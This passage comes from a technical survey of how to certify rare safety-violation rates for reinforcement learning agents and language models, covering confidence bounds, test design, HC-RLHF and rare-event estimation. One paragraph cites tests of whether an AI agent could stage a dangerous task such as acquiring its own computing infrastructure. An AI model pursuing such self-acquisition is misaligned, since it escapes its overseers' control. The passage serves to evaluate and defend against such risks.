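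| Fixed total (Liu and colleagues) | Signed sum of excesses | A strictly safe policy exists, and the agent knows its cost | Tests of the final policy |
| Zero excess at the end (Zuo and colleagues) | Expected cost of the last policy | Enough episodes, with the margin from the theorem | A count of events, since the limit applies to expected cost |
| Step-wise total (Xiong and colleagues) | Severity of each unsafe state entered in training | Some policy never enters an unsafe state | The smallest possible charge, and tests of the final policy |
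| Relaxed training limit (Shperberg and colleagues) | Expected cost in training, at a looser level | The agent adapts when the limit tightens | Tests of the final policy against the deployment limit |

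## Testing the finished policy before release

The most direct way to learn how often a finished policy violates its constraint is to run it many times and count the violations. This kind of test doesn't depend on how the developers trained the policy, so it avoids the unknown quantities in the training bounds. It does require a policy that no longer changes, and rules that the testers set before they see any results. For the hospital robot, the procedure could be:

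1. Freeze the policy. The developers fix the network, the action filter and any randomness in the choice of actions. If they change one of these later, they have a new policy and must test again.
2. Fix the task distribution. The hospital decides which wards, times of day and loads to include, and in what proportions. It then draws each test delivery at random from that mix.
3. Define the event, for example any contact with a person during a delivery.
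4. Choose the highest acceptable rate, the confidence level, the number of episodes and the number of violations allowed.
5. Run the episodes independently of one another.
6. Count the episodes that contain a violation, and report an upper confidence bound along with the count.

The formulas below assume that episodes are independent. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) draws a new start state and new random disturbances for every episode, and resets the simulator so that nothing carries over. In a real hospital, deliveries on the same morning share the same staff and crowds, so they are not independent and the formulas don't apply to them directly.

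### From a count to an upper bound

Suppose the policy violates its constraint in a fraction p of episodes. The probability that n independent episodes contain no violation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record is unlikely. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about 3/n when n is large. After 100 episodes without a violation, the bound is 2.95%.

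The same equation gives the number of clean episodes needed to support a chosen limit. The hospital needs 99 for a limit of 3%, 299 for 1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. A delivery takes 100 seconds, so 29,956 of them would take one robot about 35 days of continuous work. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs, so limits that low require other methods.

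If the test finds k violations, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer would have a probability of 5%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the solution of

Σ C(n, j)·pʲ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n episodes contain a violation. With k = 0, it reduces to the equation above. With 3 violations in 1,000 episodes, the observed rate is 0.3% and the upper bound is 0.77%.

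GS and colleagues use the exact bound instead of the simpler formula many people learn, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate. They reject the simpler formula because it fails badly for rare events. If no episode has a violation, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero even after only two episodes.

### How many violations to allow

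A test that allows no violations needs the fewest episodes, but it also fails many good policies. The table shows four tests of a 1% limit at 95% confidence. Each has less than a 5% chance of passing a policy whose true violation rate is 1%, but they differ in how often they pass better policies.

| Violations allowed | Episodes needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
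|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 99.9% |

A developer who expects a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, should plan for well over 1,000 episodes, because a policy with that rate usually fails a shorter test.

The test rejects a bad policy with at least 95% probability, but this doesn't mean that 95% of the policies that pass are good. Suppose that 90 of every 100 policies tested have a true violation rate just above 1%, and the other ten have a rate of 0.1%. On average, about 4.5 of the bad policies and 7.4 of the good ones will pass the 299-episode test, so about 38% of the policies that pass are bad.

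The bound also applies only to detected violations. If the observers miss half of the contacts, the true rate may be twice the bound.

A bound per episode has to be converted before it describes a period of use. If the robot makes 100 deliveries a day, a rate of 1% means one violating delivery a day on average. When a violation takes several steps, the conversion also depends on how much progress the agent loses after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task in stages, such as acquiring its own computing infrastructure. In one of their examples, testers start the agent ten times at each of four milestones, and it fails every time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the testers can conclude with 97.5% confidence that its probability of completing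 the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test can't check this.

### CORE-RL, a current example

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for buyers who can't inspect the policy they are buying. The buyer sends observations to the vendor's software, receives actions, and judges the policy only by what happens.

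An episode counts as a failure if the agent doesn't complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a set limit. Requiring completion prevents an agent from passing by doing nothing or by ending episodes before anything can go wrong. The agent passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%.

The researchers tested this procedure on three simulated tasks. In one, a four-legged robot had to run without breaking a speed limit. In the other two, a point-shaped robot or a car had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. For each task, they trained one agent with each of four algorithms: two common unconstrained ones, PPO and TRPO, and a Lagrangian version of each. They then froze the agents and ran 10,000 episodes at each of nine levels of disturbance to the sensors and actions, including no disturbance.

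They wanted 90% confidence that all nine bounds for an agent were correct. If each bound had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be much higher. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, dividing the 10% by nine to allow each bound a 1.1% chance of being wrong. This works even if the errors are related.

Without disturbances, only two of the 12 agents passed. Both came from the Lagrangian version of TRPO.

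| Task (Lagrangian TRPO agent) | Task not completed | Over the safety budget | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Car | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |
| Point robot | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |

The car's observed failure rate was below 5%, but the upper bound on that rate was just above 5%. Without the Bonferroni correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the car would have passed. If the researchers had counted only safety violations, five of the 12 agents would have passed.

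The disturbances affected some agents much more than others. Random errors of up to 10% in the point robot's actions hardly changed its failure rate. But sensor noise scaled to 5% of each reading's range raised the rate from 2.9% to 38.9%, and the share of episodes over the safety budget rose from 2.1% to 11.2%. The buyer of a robot with poor sensors would therefore learn little from a certificate based on the noise-free simulator.

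The definition of a violation had an even larger effect. The Lagrangian agents trained with a limit of 25 on their average cost, but an episode counted as a violation in the test only if its cost exceeded a budget of 100. The two agents that passed had average costs of about 30, above their training limit. GS and colleagues also recalculated the results with other budgets. Across nine settings with small adversarial disturbances, the average upper bound for the four-legged robot was about 3% with a budget of 100 and 80% with a budget of 25. A budget above the average limit can be reasonable because costs vary between episodes, but a buyer who sees only "pass" can't tell which budget the testers used.

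Each certificate also applies to only one network, because the researchers trained one agent per algorithm and task. A second training run with the same algorithm could produce an agent that fails.

### Choosing a policy after seeing the results

*Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) states the exact binomial bound as a guarantee for one fixed policy. But developers often test many policies, which might come from different training runs or different points in one run, and release the best.

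Suppose a developer has 20 candidates, all with a true violation rate of 3%. A single candidate has a 4.9% chance of getting through 99 episodes without a violation. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ = 63%.

The developer can then release that candidate with no recorded violations and a reported bound of just under 3%. Even if every candidate had a true violation rate of 5%, the chance that at least one passed would be 12%, compared with 0.6% for a single candidate.

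The simplest remedy is to use the first test only to choose a winner, then test the winner again on new episodes. A winner with a true rate of 3% has a 4.9% chance of passing the second test, however many candidates it beat in the first. The two tests take 20 × 99 + 99 = 2,079 episodes. The problem returns if the winner fails and the developer tries the runner-up, or if the developer retrains the policy after a failed test and submits new versions until one passes.

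The developer could instead correct for the number of candidates. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the requirement from 99 to 197 clean episodes for each candidate, or 3,940 in total. This takes more episodes than a second test, but the developer may release any candidate that passes.

GS and colleagues corrected for nine levels of disturbance but not for the choice among four agents. A buyer who used their results to pick the best agent should divide the 10% by 36 (nine levels times four agents). With 10,000 episodes per setting, this makes little difference. The point robot's bound would rise from 3.28% to about 3.4%, and the agent would still pass. Corrections have a larger effect when tests are small or when the aim is to rank every policy against every other. Twenty policies form 190 pairs, and *AnyRank* (2026) points out that the number of pairs grows with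 the square of the number of policies, which can make real differences hard to detect.

### Stopping a test early

A developer who chooses when to stop testing can also pass by luck. According to GS and colleagues, showing with 90% confidence that a policy fails in at most 5% of episodes takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. They suggest adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible.

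If testers follow this advice by checking the policy at 45 episodes and, each time it fails, continuing to 77, 105 and then 132, each extra check gives a bad policy another chance to pass. A policy with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 10% chance of passing at any one of these points if the testers chose it in advance, but about a 20% chance of passing at one or more of the four. If the testers were willing to continue forever, it would eventually pass. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only if the testers fix the number of episodes beforehand or correct for the extra checks.

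If passing requires zero violations, testers can stop at the first violation without changing the result, because the policy has already failed.

Other tests remain valid whenever the testers stop. *AnyRank* builds on a family of these called safe anytime-valid inference. A simple example for a 1% limit uses a running score that starts at 1. After each clean episode, the testers multiply the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. After each violation, they multiply it by 0.1. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

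0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. If the true rate is higher, the average multiplier is below 1. The score then has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the testers look. They can therefore pass the policy, at 95% confidence, as soon as the score reaches 20.

This takes 332 episodes with no violations or 587 with one, compared with 299 and 473 for the fixed tests. It needs more episodes because the testers can stop at any time. The multipliers in this example suit a policy with a true violation rate near 0.1%, and the testers have to choose them before they begin.

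Testers with a small budget may prefer to set a maximum number of episodes. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) takes this approach to compare two robot policies when few trials are available. In simulated comparisons reported in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), sequential tests needed 25% to 35% fewer trials than a fixed batch of 2,000. These tests decide which of two policies is better, so the saving may differ when testing a policy against a fixed violation limit.

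### Building the test into training

A developer can make the final test part of the training algorithm. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm produces from it, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values unacceptable. The user chooses g and the permitted error δ. Across all the datasets it might receive, the algorithm may return an unacceptable policy in at most a fraction δ of cases.

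HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applies this idea to language models. Like Safe RLHF, it starts with a reward model and a cost model fitted to people's comparisons. It then splits the available prompts into a training set and a set that stays unused until the end.

During training, the algorithm maximises the average reward subject to a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

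average cost + K × (standard deviation of the costs) ≤ τ.

τ is the limit on average cost, normally zero. K depends on δ and on the number of answers. The researchers make K larger than an ordinary confidence bound would require, because training checks the same prompts again and again, and the costs on those prompts can come to look too low. The rest of the training works much as in Safe RLHF.

The finished model then answers the m prompts in the second set, and the cost model scores the answers. The algorithm calculates an upper bound on the average cost,

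average cost + t × (standard deviation of the costs)/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-test and is about 1.28 for large m and δ = 0.1. If the bound is at most τ, the algorithm returns the model. (The printed algorithm compares the average cost with zero instead of τ, which makes no difference when τ is zero.) If the bound is higher, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can go back to an earlier model or collect more data.

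By the main theorem, the probability that the algorithm returns a model whose true average cost is above τ is at most δ. "No Solution Found" counts as safe, so an algorithm that never returned a model would also satisfy the theorem. The proof assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the sample average follows a normal distribution. The second assumption is a reasonable approximation for thousands of answers unless a few of them have enormous costs.

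### How HC-RLHF performed

The researchers trained three small language models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B) to compare HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF. The learned cost model classified 97% to 99% of the HC-RLHF answers as safe.

The language model gpt-4o-mini compared answers from models trained with HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts. For Llama3.2-3B, it judged the HC-RLHF answer less harmful in 46 cases and the Safe RLHF answer less harmful in 29, with 25 ties. For Qwen2.5-3B, HC-RLHF led 49 to 33, with 18 ties. HC-RLHF also did better on helpfulness, by 55 to 30 for Llama and 57 to 29 for Qwen. The researchers report a similar trend for the smallest model but omit the figures. With only 100 prompts, the leads in harmlessness are close to what chance could produce.

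To check the theorem, they repeated the whole procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, using resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.1. None of the 30 models had an average cost above zero on a large held-out dataset. With no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of returning an unsafe model is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. This barely supports the promised 10% limit, and the calculation assumes that the trials are independent even though the resampled training sets overlap.

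Every candidate in these trials also passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting a bad model. The candidates probably all passed because the pessimistic constraint used in training was stricter than the test. With 4,000 held-out prompts, a model can pass the test with an average cost only about 0.02 standard deviations below zero. If each training batch contained 128 answers, as the reported settings suggest, the training constraint required a margin of about half a standard deviation.

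In another experiment, the researchers tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 with Llama3.2-3B. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest. They ran each case once and acknowledge that one run is too few to estimate a failure rate.

### What the HC-RLHF guarantee covers

The theorem limits an average score, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones, as in Safe RLHF. In the experiments, the average costs met the limit, but the cost model classified between 1% and 3% of the answers as harmful. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) presents a method for treatment decisions in medicine and public policy that instead limits the probability that the policy harms an individual, which is much closer to a violation rate.

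A more basic problem is that the limit of zero has no clear meaning. HC-RLHF fits its cost model only to comparisons between pairs of answers, and the predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding the same number to every cost leaves the predictions unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single score from such a model therefore has no probabilistic meaning without further calibration.

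For example, suppose the held-out answers have an average cost of −1 and the language model passes. If we add 2 to every cost, the new cost model fits the human comparisons exactly as well as the old one, but the average cost is now 1 and the same language model fails. We can't use the comparisons to determine which version is right. Details of the training, such as the network's starting values, determine where zero falls, and it may not fall at the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

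The safe-or-unsafe labels in *Safe RLHF* tie a cost of zero to people's judgements, though imperfectly. In a toy calculation in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, having to rank about five answers correctly raises the cost of an answer labelled safe to about 0.1, which counts as unsafe. The HC-RLHF researchers removed the label terms, which they describe as artificially inflating and deflating the costs. They still treat zero as the line between safe and harmful answers, both in the constraint and when counting failed trials. The paper describes no calibration that would justify this, so it doesn't answer the objection.

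Testing on the held-out prompts can't detect this error, because the same cost model scores the answers. It also can't detect harmful answers that the language model has learned to give and that the cost model fails to recognize as harmful. The comparisons by gpt-4o-mini don't depend on the zero, so they are better evidence that the method reduces harm, although the samples are small.

Comparing the new model with an older one avoids the problem of where to set zero on the cost scale, because adding a constant to every cost doesn't change the difference between them. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with HC-RLHF, takes this approach. It compares the two models' costs at every percentile and lets developers give extra weight to the highest costs. But the constraint adds up only the percentiles at which the new model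 is better, so meeting it doesn't prove that the worst answers have improved. The method also still relies on a learned cost model.

Thomas and colleagues describe a comparison that needs no cost model. The user marks each run with a 1 if undesirable behaviour occurred and a 0 if it didn't. The method then guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no more likely than the old one to produce that behaviour. They tested it on simulated insulin treatment for diabetes, measuring how often blood sugar fell dangerously low. Over 200 trials, their algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

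A developer who wants an absolute rate can use the same yes-or-no labels with the exact binomial bound. For example, reviewers could read the language model's answers to the 4,000 held-out prompts and mark each as harmful or acceptable. If they found 25 harmful answers, the observed rate would be 0.63% and the 95% upper bound 0.87%. The cost model could still guide training, but its errors would no longer affect the test. The t-test should not replace the exact bound here, because it would again give an upper bound of zero if reviewers found no harmful answers.

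## Estimating violations too rare for direct testing

A direct test measures a violation rate well only if it produces enough violations. If the hospital robot violates its constraint in one delivery in 10,000, measuring that rate to within about 10% takes roughly a million test deliveries, or about 27 years for one robot making 100 deliveries a day. Importance sampling, predictor-guided search and extrapolation can reduce the number of test deliveries needed, but each requires some control over the test conditions.

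### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers make dangerous conditions more common than they are in real use, then correct for this when they count violations. Let P(x) be the probability of condition x in real use, and Q(x) its probability in the test. A violation under condition x counts as

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

instead of 1. The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of episodes. If a condition is 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use, its weight is 0.001, so the two changes cancel out on average. This works only if Q(x) is above zero for every condition in which a violation can happen in real use.

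Suppose the robot hits someone only when a person steps out of a doorway right in front of it. Someone steps out in one delivery in 1,000, and the robot hits them one time in ten, so the true collision rate is 0.0001 per delivery. In a simulator, testers can make somebody step out in every episode. They can then expect about 100 collisions in 1,000 episodes. Each collision has a weight of 0.001, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.0001.

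The relative standard error, which is the typical random error divided by the true rate, is

√(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)) = 9.5%.

Direct testing needs about 1.1 million episodes to do as well.

One wrong weight can badly distort this estimate. If a software bug gives one of the 100 collisions a weight of 1, the weights add up to 1.099 and the estimated rate is 0.0011, eleven times too high. An error in P is harder to notice. The weight of 0.001 relies on the hospital's estimate that people step out in one delivery in 1,000. If they actually do so in one delivery in 200, the true collision rate is 0.0005, but the test still gives 0.0001 with an apparent error of 9.5%. Running more episodes would shrink the apparent error without correcting the estimate.

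The testers may also not know all the ways the robot can fail. Suppose it also clips someone's heels while reversing in one ordinary delivery in 10,000, so the total rate is about 0.0002. A test in which somebody steps out of a doorway every time never includes an ordinary delivery, so it misses half the violations. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows the same problem in a small mathematical example with three separate failure regions. A method that used early results to decide where to sample next failed to find the third region, which biased its estimate.

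A common precaution is to include some ordinary conditions in the test, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does for language models. This limits how large the weights can get. If 10% of the robot's test episodes are ordinary deliveries, no weight can exceed about 10. But 1,000 episodes then include only about 100 ordinary deliveries, so the chance of observing a reversing collision is about 1%. The estimator is correct on average, but in the 99% of tests without such a collision it gives about 0.0001, half the true rate. In the other 1%, a single collision with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 0.01, roughly 50 times the true rate.

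Large weights are especially common when testers change the probabilities at every step, because the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. A weight of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives an episode weight of about 21,000, while a weight of 0.99 at each step gives about 0.00004.

### Sampling from a less safe model

With language models, testers can leave the prompt unchanged and make the model itself more likely to misbehave. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they could mix the two models'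 predictions or switch back to the original partway through an answer.

The tests covered five models and 313 harmful requests. The estimates agreed with those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, with 500 answers enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Direct sampling also showed that small probabilities matter when a request is repeated many times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, using its most probable words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

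Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. For their most easily verified events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, the average 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in ten million was 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. The researchers chose events whose probabilities they could check independently, so these results don't show that the method works equally well for harmful actions by a large agent.

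To calculate the weights, testers need the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) under both models, which a vendor may not provide. These methods also estimate the probability of a violation for a fixed prompt, whereas a deployed agent receives many prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

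### Using a predictor to choose tests

Testers often don't know which conditions are dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network f(x) to predict the probability that an agent would fail from start state x. Their final humanoid agent failed only once in about 110,000 episodes, too rarely to train the predictor on that agent's failures alone, so they used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. The network also took the stage of training as an input so that it could account for the agent's improvement.

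To find a failure, they drew many start states, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew start states from the normal distribution and accepted each state x with probability √f(x), where f(x) is its predicted risk of failure. A state with a 1% predicted risk is therefore ten times as likely to be accepted as one with a 0.01% predicted risk. They then weighted each failure in proportion to 1/√f(x). Using the square root gives the estimate the smallest random error if the predictor is perfect and chance affects the outcome after the start.

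In one task, an agent drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the other, a simulated humanoid had to stand without falling. The search figures below are medians over five agents, and the last column shows the saving the paper reports.

| Aim | Task | Random testing (episodes) | With predictor (episodes) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
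| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with 95% probability | Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with 95% probability | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Choosing test episodes carefully saves much less testing for estimating a failure rate than for finding a failure, because an estimate has to cover every important kind of failure, while a search needs to find only one. One failure in five carefully chosen episodes doesn't mean that the agent fails 20% of the time in normal use.

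The method can miss failures that only the final agent has. Suppose the hospital robot learns to reverse out of crowds only near the end of training. Its earlier versions never hit anyone while reversing, so the predictor has no examples of this failure and may give these situations a very low risk. The test then rarely includes them, and the estimated rate is usually too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge these problems and suggest running an ordinary test alongside the guided one and using its result if it finds several failures. They also checked their estimates against ordinary tests of 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. The results agreed, which suggests that the predictor covered the important failures in these tasks, but this check isn't possible when direct testing is impractical.

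Failures during training can also differ from those of the finished agent simply because the policy and its conditions differ. In *BlinkMimic* (2026), which trains a simulated humanoid to copy recorded movements, the training policy is noisy and faces randomised conditions, while the deployed policy uses an average of the network's recent weights. The method therefore runs the averaged policy under deployment conditions at regular intervals and records where it fails.

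### A recent successor on walking robots and a robot arm

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) train their predictor on the policy they are currently improving. In their multi-round experiments, they collect new outcomes after each round of training. The predictor therefore depends less on old failures, but the current policy must still fail often enough to provide examples.

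One of their tests used a simulated four-legged robot crossing uneven ground. The predictor scored 10,000 possible bumps and hollows, which differed in position, radius and height. The test usually favoured high-scoring terrain but left a 1% share for uniform sampling so that every candidate remained possible. This share keeps the weight of any single step at or below 100. Because an episode has many steps, the researchers also used a guard that could switch back to uniform sampling depending on the accumulated weight.

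The original policy's estimated failure rate was 3.58 in 10,000, based on about 120,000 episodes. An ordinary test of that size would produce about 43 failures on average, whereas the guided test produced at least 681. The improved policy's estimated rate was 1.47 in 10,000. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) also adapt the sampling to the system's current state in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. They tested their method on four systems and report more accurate estimates than the methods they compared it with.

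He and colleagues also tested a physical robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. In 50 trials, the original policy had a weighted failure rate of 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. They calculated the effective sample size as

(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights) = 12.4.

For measuring an average over ordinary scenes, the 50 unevenly weighted trials were about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones. Some unevenness is intentional, since risky scenes should have small weights. At this failure rate, 50 ordinary trials would give an interval about 17 percentage points wide, so the guided trials were still more precise. But the reported interval leaves out uncertainty in the predictor and applies only to the candidate scenes that the researchers prepared.

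### Extrapolating from the highest risks

Extrapolation doesn't require testers to cause many violations. It uses the riskiest conditions in a small test to predict how risky the worst conditions will be in a much larger deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate a probability p for each test prompt that the model will produce a particular unwanted output. They then convert it to a score,

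ψ = −log(−log p).

Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts whose score is higher than ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

is often a good approximation. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, but the plus sign follows from its previous equation.)

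For example, suppose the fitted line gives p = 0.0001 for the riskiest prompt in 100 and p = 0.001 for the riskiest in 1,000. On a base-10 scale, −log p falls from 4 to 3. The formula multiplies it by the same factor, three quarters, with each further tenfold increase in n, giving 2.25 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.69 for the riskiest in 100,000, or p of about 2%. Because this is the risk of a single extreme prompt, testers have to combine the forecast for the most dangerous prompts with the measured probabilities for the rest to estimate how often violations will happen overall.

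Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of an unwanted output for any prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, an extrapolation of up to nearly three orders of magnitude. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. If these figures describe the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In another setting, with 900 test prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues also used 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability of at least one unwanted output across the whole deployment, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of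 20.

These tests assumed that the small and large sets of prompts came from the same distribution. Even then, the small set can lack a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. If this kind makes up one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million prompts would contain about 100. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that the forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

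One paper argues that a better forecasting formula can't make rare violations predictable if common inputs reveal little about rare ones. The researchers instead trained a model to make its highest risks easier to predict. They did the same with a reinforcement learning agent that had to reach a goal in a grid with rare traps. This training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, although training the agent only to earn more reward had a similar effect.

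Deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous, and extrapolation avoids it. But testers still need a risk score for each condition. Jones and colleagues got theirs from token probabilities or by sampling 100 to 500 answers to the same prompt. The hospital could similarly restart the same corridor scene hundreds of times in a simulator, but not with real patients and nurses.

### When nobody can choose or repeat the conditions

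A working hospital can't arrange for patients to step in front of the robot, and it can't replay a delivery exactly. It can still reweight its records to match a new mix of wards if it has enough deliveries from each, but reweighting can't reveal kinds of violations that the records don't contain.

The hospital can also count near misses, which are usually more common than violations. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 deliveries without a collision but passes within ten centimetres of someone in 100 of them. If one collision occurs for every 100 near misses, the collision rate is about one in 10,000 deliveries. If one occurs for every 1,000, the rate is about one in 100,000. The hospital can't tell from its records which ratio is right, and without the ratio it can't use near misses to improve the upper bound it gets from 10,000 deliveries without a collision.

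The hospital might take the ratio from an older robot or a simulator, but the ratio can change with the policy. A robot that learns to pass people closely and precisely may have more near misses and fewer collisions. One that learns to keep its distance from people it can see may have far fewer near misses but still hit people behind it. Extrapolating from the closest distances has the same weakness, because the robot may have no close passes before it hits someone it didn't see.

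When a human safety driver takes control of a self-driving car, developers sometimes investigate whether the car would otherwise have crashed. This makes the near miss more informative, but the result depends on how well they can reconstruct what would have happened.

Without a reliable link, the remaining option is to pool exposure from many units. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how long this would take for road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives the distances needed for 95% confidence and the time a fleet of 100 autonomous cars would take to cover them, driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour.

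| Event | Show that the fleet's rate is at most the human rate, if no events occur | Measure the fleet's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | Show that the fleet's rate is 20% below the human rate (80% chance of detecting the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 8.8 billion miles, 400 years | 11 billion miles, 500 years |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles, 2 months | 125 million miles, 5.7 years | 161 million miles, 7.3 years |
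| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles, 1 month | 51 million miles, 2.3 years | 65 million miles, 3 years |

Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This hardly affects the table, because the tests with no events use the binomial distribution and about 100 deaths are expected in each of the longer tests.

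Pooling deliveries from many hospital robots is much faster. With 1,000 robots each making 100 deliveries a day, 3 million deliveries without a violation would take only 30 days and would support an upper limit of one violation per million deliveries, provided the deliveries were independent. However, this limit would apply to the average over all the hospitals, and a single hospital could have a much higher rate. Deliveries made before a software update count towards the new version's record only if there is separate evidence that the update didn't make the robots more dangerous.

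## Estimating a rate from one unbroken run

Suppose the hospital robot works all day and nobody returns it to a start state. Its violations form one long record, and the formulas for release tests don't apply to it. The steps are not independent trials, because a robot wedged against a bed will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Each delivery begins wherever the last one ended, so there is no known distribution of starts. The record also ends if the robot falls down a staircase.

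Even counting events is harder in an unbroken run. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let simulated robots keep driving after a collision during training. They note that a stuck robot can hit the same obstacle repeatedly from almost the same angle, often as part of a single failure. One version of their method stores a new collision only if the robot's heading has changed enough since the last one. The hospital could use a similar rule, although the remaining events might still be related.

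### The long-run violation rate

Let c_t be 1 if the robot is in violation at step t and 0 otherwise. The long-run violation rate is the value that the average approaches as the run gets longer:

v = lim (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n)/n, as n → ∞.

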